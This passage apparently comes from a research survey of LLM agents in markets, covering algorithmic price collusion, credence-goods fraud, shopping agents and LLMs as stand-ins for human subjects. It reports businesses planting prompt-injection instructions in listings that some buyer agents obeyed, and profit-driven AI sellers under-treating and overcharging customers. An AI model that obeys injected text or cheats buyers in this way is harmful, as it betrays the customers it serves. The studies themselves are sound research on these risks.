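|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 19 |
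| DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | $2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | $1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | $1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| All four | $1.41 | 2% | 5 |

On average, the mixed markets captured 31% of the possible extra profit and the single-model markets captured 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with all four models did much worse than the single-model average, and half of its runs ended near the Nash price.

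Gemini tended to raise market prices because its agents always opened at $3.00, while Claude's always opened at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, until the Gemini and Claude agents largely stopped reacting to their rivals, so markets with Gemini usually ended at higher prices. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the price stopped changing at $3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half the Nash profit.

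The GPT agents never stopped moving their prices towards their rivals', and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling. When all four sellers ran on GPT, the price usually drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurt both sellers and customers.

Gemini raised prices but profited less than the models that followed its increases. In the market with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents $1.79. The DeepSeek agents captured 87% of the possible extra profit per seller, and the Gemini agents 59%. Gemini could have matched its rivals' lower prices, but after the first 30 periods its agents cut their prices in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time.

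Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. With all four models together, the order was the same except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee compares this to the theory of price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and loses sales to followers that charge slightly less.

However, leading on price does not always cost money. In a typical run of Keppo and colleagues' market with a larger and a smaller model, the larger model kept its price high until the smaller one followed, then undercut it by about 5 cents.

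Lee's evidence about particular combinations of models is limited. On the main statistical test, none of the seven mixed markets differed clearly from its single-model counterparts after correction for the number of comparisons. The result for all four models is the most convincing, because it was nearly identical in two separate batches of ten runs. The ranking of the models will probably not last, because companies often replace their cheapest models.

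### Can both pricing studies be right?

Keppo and colleagues found that differences between sellers weaken collusion, while Lee found that mixing models makes no clear difference on average. These findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Lee changed only the LLM and gave every seller the same goal and information, whereas Keppo and colleagues mostly changed the goal or the information. When they changed only the size of the model, the price barely moved, which fits Lee's result. Fish and colleagues also report that prices stayed high when two sellers used different pricing agents.

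When agents are set up differently from each other, prices can also stay high without ever settling. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record of prices with one that saw only summaries of its own results. The agent with the full record set a high price, and the other learned to charge slightly less. The first agent then sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers and raised it again.

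Mixing sellers' models can raise profits without raising prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, markets with both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers had the highest total seller profit, although prices ended just below the competitive equilibrium price. When all the sellers were GPT-4.1, they consistently charged more than that. The mixed sellers may have profited more by completing more trades.

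### LLMs against older pricing programs

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program that had already learned to set prices against another such program. In one version the program kept its learned strategy, and in the other it continued learning. Prices did not settle in any of the 20 runs. The LLM tried to hold its price steady, but the program's price kept jumping, and the LLM lowered its own in response.

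The researchers conclude that this pairing breaks up collusion. It clearly prevented stable prices, but its effect on the price level is less certain. In the final period, the lower of the two prices averaged $1.51 when the program had stopped learning and $1.58 when it was still learning. The $1.58 average is 8% above the Nash price, about the same margin as in the unequal-information market.

The researchers link their result to a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose if both adopted pricing software, but not if only one did.

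LLM agents can also profit from rivals that learn more slowly. In Bichler and colleagues' market for identical goods, programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices. LLM agents adapted much faster and earned more by undercutting them. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to work out what each of their own alternative prices would have earned. LLM agents facing a simple program that always undercut its rival learned to set a high price for it to follow, which kept both prices well above cost.

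### When people decide whether to use the algorithm

Real firms can also switch their pricing software off. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann and colleagues tested what happens when people have that choice. Their algorithm was a fixed rule that Q-learning had produced, not an LLM. They used the market with two sellers and 60 simulated customers, where the best joint price is 4.

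The algorithm charges 4 as long as both sellers charged 4 in the last round. If the rival undercuts it, the algorithm charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1, and then returns to 4. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable, because a rival who charges 3 earns 180 in that round and at most 30 in the next, for a total of at most 210, compared with 240 for charging 4 twice.

The 300 participants formed three equal groups, and each person played five games. One group set prices without help. Participants in the second could let the algorithm set their prices for a whole game. Those in the third could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round.

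Between 45% and 86% of participants, depending on the group and the game, adopted the algorithm, which colludes perfectly with a copy of itself. More people adopted it when they could override it, but adoption fell over time in both groups. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could hand over control. By the last game, access to the algorithm had made the market more competitive, and prices were significantly lower in both groups that could adopt it than in the group that could not. Normann and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to participants who repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices.

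*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) studied how people design their own pricing rules, sometimes with an LLM's advice. Its 966 paid participants competed in pairs over five games of 50 periods. Before each game, they chose a starting price between 2 and 10 and set rules for what to do after winning or losing a sale, such as matching or undercutting the rival.

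Access to a neutral LLM adviser did not raise prices significantly, although 74% of participants with access sent it at least one message. A written warning about price wars raised prices, and adding an adviser that encouraged cooperation had no further effect. Prices were highest when participants could select a ready-made "tit-for-tat" rule with one click and were told on screen that both sellers would earn more if they used it with a starting price of 10.

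The researchers then had LLMs design rules and compete with each other in the same market. Reasoning models charged substantially more than people did, while models without reasoning charged low prices. The reasoning models often chose tit-for-tat, and the others more often chose to undercut. This experiment compares AI with people more directly than most AI pricing experiments do. It supports the view that some AI sellers compete less than people do, at least when they commit to a rule in advance.

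### When people and LLMs compete directly

The best strategy in an auction can also depend on whether the rivals are LLMs. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers auctions for items whose value is uncertain but the same for all bidders. The LLM bidders ran on ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The human bidders were simulated, and some followed the equilibrium strategy.

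When the LLMs valued the item highly, they bid less than their estimates but still too much, and suffered from the winner's curse. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the problem. The equilibrium strategy is the best reply to rivals who also bid cautiously, but it was sometimes not the best reply to aggressive LLM bidders. Against aggressive rivals, a cautious bidder usually wins only with an estimate far above theirs, which is more likely to be too high.

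Since no real people bid in these auctions, the study can't show whether people would notice this and adjust. In a guessing game in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), however, paid participants chose significantly lower numbers against LLMs than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero, the Nash equilibrium. Most of the change came from people who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose zero said they expected LLMs to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

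A market experiment could test for such changes by comparing groups of people, groups of agents and mixed groups. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes prediction markets in which participants in all three kinds of group bet on whether scientific findings would replicate.

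## Do AI buyers protect themselves when they cannot check quality?

Customers in the pricing experiments knew what they were getting, so the only danger was paying too much. A car owner at a garage also has to worry whether a repair was necessary and whether the mechanic did it. In laboratory versions of such markets, AI buyers look at the price and mostly overlook the seller's incentive to cheat. Insisting on low prices gives them some protection, but they miss most of the benefits of honest service. Agents that shop for people in simulated stores tend to take the first offer, and some will pay extra because of claims they can't check.

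### Three ways to cheat

Economists call car repairs, medical treatment and similar services credence goods. The seller can find out what the buyer needs, but the buyer can't, and may never learn whether they got it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three kinds of fraud:

- Under-treatment: the seller does too little, and the problem remains.
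- Over-treatment: the seller does more than necessary, such as replacing parts that still work.
- Overcharging: the seller bills for work they did not do.

In their experiment, a buyer's problem is equally likely to be small or big. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both. The buyer gains 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer must commit to a seller before the diagnosis.

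Without other rules, a selfish seller always provides the small treatment and charges for the big one. The treatment then works half the time and is worth 5 on average, so buying makes sense only if the big treatment costs 3 or less. A liability rule forces the seller to solve the problem. The seller can still charge for the big treatment every time, but even at a price of 8 the buyer is sure to gain 2.

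### How prices can reveal a seller's intentions

Under another rule, verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment they received, so the seller can charge only for that one. This prevents overcharging but not the other two frauds. But the buyer can predict what a selfish seller will do by comparing the treatments' markups (price minus cost). Such a seller prefers the treatment with the higher markup and has no reason to cheat if the markups are equal.

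| Price of small and big treatment | Markups | What a selfish seller provides | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | The right treatment | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 and −1 | Always the small one | 2 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Always the big one | 2 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | Always the small one | −1 |

A buyer who compares only prices will choose a seller who charges 3 for the small treatment and 5 for the big one over a seller who charges 3 and 7. But a seller who charges 5 for the big treatment would lose money on it and so never provides it. Choosing the lower prices therefore costs the buyer 3 on average. This reasoning assumes that sellers are honest when cheating earns them nothing extra.

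### How people fared

Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of liability, verifiability, competition and reputation with 936 students, who played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Competition let buyers choose among all four sellers instead of being matched with one, and reputation let them recognise sellers they had dealt with before.

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Without competition or reputation, it raised the share of buyers who bought from 45% to 82%, while verifiability raised it only to 50%. In both markets without liability, sellers under-treated more than half of the big problems, and buyers earned about 1 per round, less than they would have earned by staying out.

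Verifiability failed partly because sellers set equal markups in only about 4% of their offers. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which split the gains equally if the seller is honest but let the seller earn more by under-treating. Even with equal markups, 40% of buyers with small problems got the big treatment. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller earns 2 either way, but the buyer earns 6 from a small treatment and only 2 from an unnecessary big one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers over-treated because they disliked earning less than the buyer.

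Human buyers learned slowly from being cheated. In the markets without liability, 57% of buyers bought again in the round after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after under-treatment. Reputation on its own cut overcharging from 88% to 62% but did not reduce under-treatment. Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought in more buyers but did not make sellers more honest.

### One round with GPT-5.1

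*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* repeats the version with competition, using GPT-5.1 for all eight traders. The researchers gave some sellers no goal and told others to maximise their own profit, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise their combined payoff with the buyer. They ran each one-round market 50 times.

With liability, every buyer bought. With no rules, almost all buyers bought from sellers who maximised the total payoff, whose prices averaged 2 and 6, but nobody bought from any other sellers. Avoiding sellers with no goal or a profit goal was wise, because they always intended to under-treat and overcharge. But buyers also avoided the fair sellers, who mostly intended to be honest.

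In the markets with verifiability, sellers with a profit goal charged on average 5 for the small treatment and 9 for the large one. The markups are equal, so a buyer who trusts the theory expects to gain 3, but nobody bought. Sellers without a goal charged 4 and 7, which makes the small treatment more profitable for them. Everyone bought, although a buyer who receives only small treatments at that price gains 1 on average.

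The buyers seem to have responded to the lower price and ignored the markups. Yet turning down the prices of 5 and 9 saved the buyers money, because the sellers with a profit goal intended to under-treat at those prices too, even though honesty would have cost these sellers nothing. Understanding markups would therefore not have been enough to protect a buyer from them.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

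The researchers also ran 16-round markets, running each version 15 times. Prices fell over the first few rounds, which drew in buyers who had stayed out. The table compares these markets with the human markets that had competition. None of the markets in the table had reputation. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| Sellers | Buyers who bought | Buyers per active seller | Average price paid | Big problems under-treated | Buyer's gain, reported | Buyer's gain, recalculated |
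|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No verifiability** | | | | | | |
| People | 73% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 73% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AI, no goal | 77% | 3.0 | 4.7 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| AI, own profit | 67% | 3.2 | 3.9 | 100% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| AI, fairness | 100% | 3.9 | 4.4 | 2% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| AI, total payoff | 100% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 6% | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| **Verifiability** | | | | | | |
| People | 88% | 1.6 | 5.2 | 53% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
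| AI, no goal | 99% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 100% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| AI, own profit | 89% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 97% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| AI, fairness | 94% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AI, total payoff | 100% | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3% | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The AI sellers' honesty depended almost entirely on their instructions. Sellers with no goal or a profit goal under-treated nearly every big problem, sellers with other goals did so for almost none, and human sellers fell in between. Honesty could be unprofitable without verifiability, where sellers who maximised the total payoff lost about 0.8 per round, which no real firm could sustain.

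AI markets were also much more concentrated than human ones. Typically, three or four of the four AI buyers chose the same seller, whereas human sellers who had any customers averaged about 1.5. This is to be expected when copies of one model see the same prices and look for the cheapest.

The paper concludes that AI buyers take part much more than people do. The difference is clear with the fair and total-payoff sellers, but without verifiability the other AI sellers attracted 77% and 67% of buyers, close to the 73% in the human experiments.

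The reported gains are harder to compare. If half of the problems are big and sellers under-treat all of them, the whole market can earn at most 12 per round on average. Yet the paper reports about 15 when sellers have a profit goal and there is no verifiability, which is possible only if well over half of the treated buyers had small problems. The last column therefore gives buyers' gains recalculated from the reported participation, prices and under-treatment, assuming that half of the problems are big. The recalculation barely changes the figures for people or for honest AI sellers.

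According to the paper, verifiability helps people but is at best neutral for AI agents. In the recalculated figures, however, it raises AI buyers' gains from 0.6 to 2.3 when sellers have no goal, and from 1.2 to 2.4 when they have a profit goal. Verifiability does not make the sellers more honest, but it stops them from charging for a treatment they did not provide.

Looking only at the price can therefore protect buyers, if crudely. At a price of 2.7, a buyer gains 2.3 on average even if the seller under-treats every big problem, more than the 1.6 from staying out. Without verifiability, AI buyers paid too much for this defence to work, and human buyers made the same mistake. Even with verifiability, AI buyers got less than half of the 5 they could have earned from an honest seller charging 3 and 7.

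The study's efficiency figures for humans and AI agents are not comparable either. Human sellers earned 1.6 when they had no customers, while AI sellers earned nothing, and the efficiency calculation deducts these payments only for humans.

Reputation did little to make the AI sellers more honest. When sellers had no goal and buyers could recognise them, under-treatment fell from 100% to 87% in the market without verifiability, but overcharging rose from 62% to 100%. Buyers kept returning to dishonest sellers whose prices were low enough. These results come from one model, so other LLMs may buy and sell differently.

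### Claude stays out, and people take the risk

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran the one-round market with both people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without liability, the Claude buyers never bought, whatever goal the sellers had, which made them even more cautious than the GPT-5.1 buyers. With liability, they always bought. About 65% of the 305 human buyers bought without liability, and about 80% bought with it.

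Human buyers benefited from trusting sellers, earning about 1.9 on average with no rules and 2.2 with verifiability, compared with 1.6 for staying out. Most human sellers were honest, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one buyer. Claude's caution made sense against Claude sellers, which usually cheated unless instructed to consider the buyer. But Claude also turned down sellers who maximised the total payoff and would have been honest at fair prices.

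Erlei also had people buy from Claude sellers that were maximising profit. Without rules, 44% to 50% of people bought, compared with 66% when the sellers were human. One version of Claude had access to 300 decisions by earlier human buyers. With verifiability, this version charged 4 and 8, while the version without the data charged 4 and 7. The equal markups at 4 and 8, a signal that the GPT-5.1 buyers had ignored, attracted 67% of the human buyers, as many as human sellers did. Claude then provided only small treatments.

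Telling buyers the seller's goal worked better than leaving them to guess it from prices. In another experiment, human sellers could let an LLM make their decisions and choose its goal. When buyers could see that goal, sellers who chose to maximise the total payoff won customers from selfish ones, and the market became much more efficient.

### Agents that take the first offer

A shopping agent can often find out about quality by asking. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how well agents do this. In the larger version, 100 AI buyers each looked for a meal or a building contractor among 300 businesses run by other AI agents. One customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched the listings, messaged businesses, received proposals and paid. The customer got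 no value from a purchase that missed any requirement.

When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the list of search results from 3 businesses to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

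Agents also rarely compared proposals. They accepted the first one they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues call this satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable offer. Unlike Simon's house seller, who had no chance to compare offers, a shopping agent can wait for more. The customer loses nothing if the proposals are equally good, but otherwise the habit rewards businesses for replying quickly rather than for being better or cheaper.

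### What an unverified claim is worth

Some businesses in the same market made false claims about awards or customer numbers, or about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid instructions in their descriptions that told the buyer's agent to choose them, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection, and false claims swayed them too.

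In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such claims are worth in money. They showed an LLM two closely matched products, added a sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the LLM chose it only half the time. The table shows the resulting premium for headphones.

| Model | "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Only a few left in stock" |
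|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% or less |

For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 product. A low premium doesn't necessarily mean a model is sceptical. Claude Sonnet also tended to favour the product with the expert recommendation when prices were equal, but it switched to the cheaper one when prices differed even slightly.

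Paying more for a product that experts recommend can be sensible if the claim is true, but the agents could not check it. GPT-4o would also pay 22% more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for headphones that 1 in 10 buyers returns, which is harder to defend because the two descriptions state the same fact. Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference between them.

Agents can also make mistakes when all the relevant information is on the screen. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs in a mock online store with eight products in two rows. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top more than tripled its odds of being chosen, and telling agents to ignore position made little difference. In a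 quarter of the tests, a product's market share rose significantly after another AI agent rewrote its description to appeal to AI buyers.

None of these three shopping studies gave people the same choices as the agents. Bansal and colleagues compare their agents with calculated benchmarks, and Buecheler and colleagues rely on earlier research to suggest that claims of scarcity sway people more than they sway LLMs. It is therefore unclear whether shopping agents are easier to mislead than the customers they represent.

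The few comparisons with real shoppers test whether agents buy the same things as people, not whether they protect themselves. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents that played customers of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus completed their tasks but chose different products from people. When they were free to buy nothing, they put something in the basket in 76 of 80 sessions. Buecheler and colleagues also cite a test based on 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which LLMs tended to buy more often than the people they imitated.

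## Can AI agents stand in for human subjects in market research?

Researchers would save a lot of time and money if AI agents could replace human subjects in experiments. Agents can help plan an experiment, but they can't yet replace the people in it. They often reproduce the direction of a human bias but get its size wrong, and their choices vary less than people's do. They do worse when several of them have to interact, as in a market.

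### The proposal

Economists often ask what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always makes the best available choice, would do in a given situation. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) proposed a counterpart called *Homo silicus*, an LLM that a researcher gives money, information and preferences, and then observes. The experiments in the paper's first version cost about $50 to run.

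In a longer version (2023, revised 2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning explain why an LLM might choose as people do. Its training text includes many examples of people deciding what to buy and how to bargain, as well as research that describes human biases directly. They answer the objection that people don't always do what they write by arguing that much of this text records real purchases or shows people reasoning about a decision.

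The researchers also repeated several experiments, including a 1986 survey in which 82% of people thought it unfair for a store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. GPT-4 agents with left-wing views always called the increase unfair, while conservative and libertarian agents were more tolerant of it. Little is known about the politics of the original participants, so it is unclear which mix of agents would represent them.

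Horton and colleagues recommend agents mainly for pilot studies, and say that experiments with people must confirm the results. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

### Models trained on human choices

The best case for AI stand-ins comes from Centaur, an LLM described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur assigned these people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models (geometric means, calculated from the paper's scores). After training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure,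 Centaur could also predict choices in a version about magic carpets.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than standing in for that person, because a model making predictions can see the person's earlier choices, while a stand-in has to make every choice itself. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur as a stand-in in three experiments and found that it behaved much like people. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur sometimes failed to adapt at all in a task where the better option changes partway through. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it kept following outdated rules more often than people do.

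Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. All 14 predicted new participants' choices in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three of them did so in 18 unfamiliar experiments. To check whether the models relied on a shortcut, such as predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices, the researchers hid what participants had seen and how their choices had turned out. The models then did worse than guessing, so they must normally use this information.

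*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can also hold for people. But the task suited the model, because each choice was independent and participants never learned whether they had chosen well. In most market experiments, traders see the result of each round and respond to it, so the finding may not apply to markets.

### Nine experiments on business decisions

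Zhang and colleagues tested 11 LLMs, none of them reasoning models, on nine experiments closer to market research. The human data came from a 2023 project in which several research groups repeated each experiment, so this benchmark is more reliable than most. An LLM passed only if its choices showed every effect the original study had predicted, each strong enough that it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

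| What people did | LLMs that passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Overreacted to forecasting errors when demand was stable, and underreacted when it was not | 11 |
| Gave a supplier partly honest forecasts, which the supplier partly trusted | 10 |
| Ordered too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones | 9 |
| Ordered more stock when they financed it themselves than when customers did | 7 |
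| Set higher reserve prices when an auction had more bidders | 5 |
| Bid less in first-price auctions if they also learned how much they had overpaid | 5 |
| Traded more efficiently when a contract presented a fixed fee as a quantity discount | 5 |
| Ordered more steadily along a supply chain when they could see each other's stock | 2 |
| Judged a product's quality by the wait for it | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs largely reproduce the human effects, but their table is less favourable, with 54 passes in 99 attempts. The best models, Qwen-32B and Qwen-72B, passed seven of the nine tests, and the smallest Llama passed one. Models succeeded in 37 of 55 attempts at experiments with a single decision-maker, but in only 17 of 44 at those where agents interacted.

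In the experiment that every model failed, customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and some may know how good it is. A long wait suggests that informed customers have bought it, while a short wait is a bad sign, like an empty restaurant. DeepSeek and the two largest Qwen models treated a long wait as good news but did not treat a short one as bad news, while the GPT models responded correctly only to the short wait. The agents in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment had similar trouble learning from what others did.

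An AI agent can also pass by erring in the same direction as people, even if the size of its errors is very different. In the forecasting experiment, the best response to the latest forecast error was to ignore it when demand was stable and to correct for 94% of it when demand was unstable. People corrected for 59% and 89%, and GPT-4 for 16% and 33%. GPT-4 passed because, like people, it corrected too much when demand was stable and too little when demand was unstable, but anyone using it to predict human forecasts would have been far off.

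The agents' choices differed from people's most in their spread. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the agents' choices would have to move, on average, to have the same distribution as people's. For Llama 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of this distance in four of the nine experiments. Agents often settled on one number and repeated it, while people kept adjusting their choices from round to round. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings reduced the distance by 12% to 76% for Qwen-32B. However, the best settings differed between experiments, and finding them required the human data that the agents were supposed to replace.

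### Why agents might differ from people

One possible cause is the training that teaches an LLM to follow instructions and give good answers after it has learned from text. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Marcel Binz and others, which found that this later training makes models less like people, across model families and sizes. Zhang and colleagues instead credit it with helping their models pass, but they didn't test any models without it.

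The training text may also be a cause. In Garcia's talk *Too Smart to be Human* (2026), agents bought 45% less of a stock when it suddenly attracted attention, whereas people tend to buy more. Garcia suggests that LLMs were trained on more advice about how to invest than descriptions of how people actually invest. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training text. Trading costs also rose with attention, and some agents gave that as their reason for not buying.

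It is unclear how much the lack of real money matters, since nobody can pay an LLM the way they pay a person. Raising the imaginary stakes changed little in the herding experiment. There is better evidence that copies of one model vary too little. The nine business experiments showed this, Feng and colleagues found it in reserve prices, and Henning and colleagues found that their agents' trading strategies varied less than people's.

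Some evidence also suggests that LLMs have picked up human rules of thumb. When Horton and colleagues told capable models that they were "very bad at math", the models overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, as people do. The researchers found no published result that the models could have copied, and suspect that the models learned the pattern from examples of people struggling with hard problems.

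### Adjusting agents to match people

If an agent doesn't behave like a person by default, a researcher can try to change its instructions, but the new instructions may work only in the experiment that inspired them. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of people who share $20 and mostly give away between $6 and $9. An agent told to offer a random amount in that range would match them, but its instructions would make no sense if it had only $5 to share. An agent told to be "self-interested but fair" could play both games.

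Manning and Horton's main test began with a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20. Both receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, someone who expects this asks for 19, and someone who thinks one step further asks for 18. The researchers wrote prompts for different depths of reasoning and found the mixture that best matched the choices of a group of fewer than 200 human players.

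They then created 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 games drawn at random from these. The adjusted agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as ordinary agents did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. This is strong evidence that a small amount of human data can improve predictions in related games. But the test covered only people's first attempt at a game, so it doesn't show whether the agents would learn as people do over many rounds of trading.

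Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, adjusted agents to specific human biases in finance. One was loss aversion, which is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. A typical human value is about 2.25, so a person needs a chance to win about $225 to accept an equal chance of losing $100. The four models started between 1.12 and 1.90, and a prompt describing an investor who finds losses particularly painful raised the figure to 3.00. A prompt that encouraged herding raised the herding rate to 90%, compared with 65% to 75% in human experiments.

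Yee and Koh conclude that LLMs are too rational by default but can be adjusted. They support the claim about adjustment better than the claim about the default, because they told their baseline agent to act as an analytical investor who relies on expected values, so it is no surprise that it seemed rational. The adjusted figures partly measure how strongly a model responds to a description of loss aversion. A researcher can produce a chosen amount of loss aversion this way, but cannot learn from it how loss-averse people will be in a new market.

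### Does the model already know the answer?

Many of these experiments are famous, so an LLM's training data may include their results. The LLM could then repeat a published result without making the decision a new participant would face. This problem, called contamination or data leakage, can make a model look like a good stand-in for human subjects when it would fail in a new experiment.

Saxena and colleagues checked whether the models in their copy of the 2008 bubble experiment recognized the original. They searched the agents' explanations for clues such as the original researchers' names. They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to name the experiment, its main result and the approximate peak price. o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the paper, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only the main result correctly. No model gave the actual peak price, which was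 close to 1,000, and most guesses were between 100 and 300.

A model can recognise an experiment without copying its result. Gemini 3 Flash could report that people had produced bubbles, yet it formed none in markets of its own copies. The test for leakage matters most for the models that did form bubbles. o3 recognised the experiment, so its bubbles are weak evidence that it reasons like people. Qwen3-14B, which resembled people most closely, showed no sign of leakage, which is reassuring but not conclusive because a model may have absorbed a result without being able to name its source.

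Another check is to disguise the experiment. Horton and colleagues translated the snow-shovel question into ten languages. They also had GPT-4 write ten versions with different goods or events, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday, and ten more meant to produce different answers. Right-wing agents were still generally more tolerant of price rises, although the pattern was weaker in translation. This suggests the result does not depend on one memorised question, but a model may not be good at writing questions that expose its own weaknesses.

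Changing the numbers or inventing new material is a stricter check for memorisation. Yee and Koh used made-up assets with names like "Asset X427" and artificial price histories. Manning and Horton adjusted their agents months before the 883,320 games in their study existed, so the models could not have memorised how people would play them.

### What researchers can use agents for

Agents are most useful before an experiment begins. They can show whether instructions are confusing and which versions of a market are worth testing on people. For example, the auctions that were harder for Shah and colleagues' agents were roughly the ones people find harder. Horton and colleagues point out that social scientists are poor at predicting the results of experiments, so agents don't have to be very accurate to help.

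Their suggestion that agents can help decide how many people to recruit is riskier. The number of people needed to measure an average with a given precision grows with the square of the spread in their choices. In the reserve-price experiment, people's choices were almost three times as spread out as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A researcher who based the sample size on the spread in Claude's choices would recruit only about an eighth of the people needed.

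Agents can also reduce the number of human subjects a study needs. Suppose agents predict an average bid of 80 across thousands of auctions, and people then bid in a random selection of those auctions. If the predictions for that selection are 6 too low on average, the corrected estimate for all the auctions is 86. This method, called prediction-powered inference, avoids systematic error even when the agents are biased. It still requires some human subjects, however, and it saves money only if the agents' predictions are fairly accurate.

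The most capable model is not necessarily the best one for this work. Small models often fail because they cannot follow the experiment, which helps explain why larger models passed more of the nine business tests. Once a model can follow the experiment, more ability can make it behave less like people, as happened in the forecasting markets and the auctions. A stronger model may therefore not make the mistakes that a researcher wants to study.

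## What do the differences mean for firms that deploy trading agents and for regulators?

A firm that uses an agent to trade or set prices wants it to make no mistakes, though researchers may want agents that make human ones. Regulators care more about how the agent affects everyone else. Their main concerns are that AI sellers can keep prices high without an agreement, when laws against price-fixing usually apply only if there is one, and that agents running on similar models may all buy or sell at the same moment. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because few agents are known to trade or set prices with real money so far.

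### Where agents already trade

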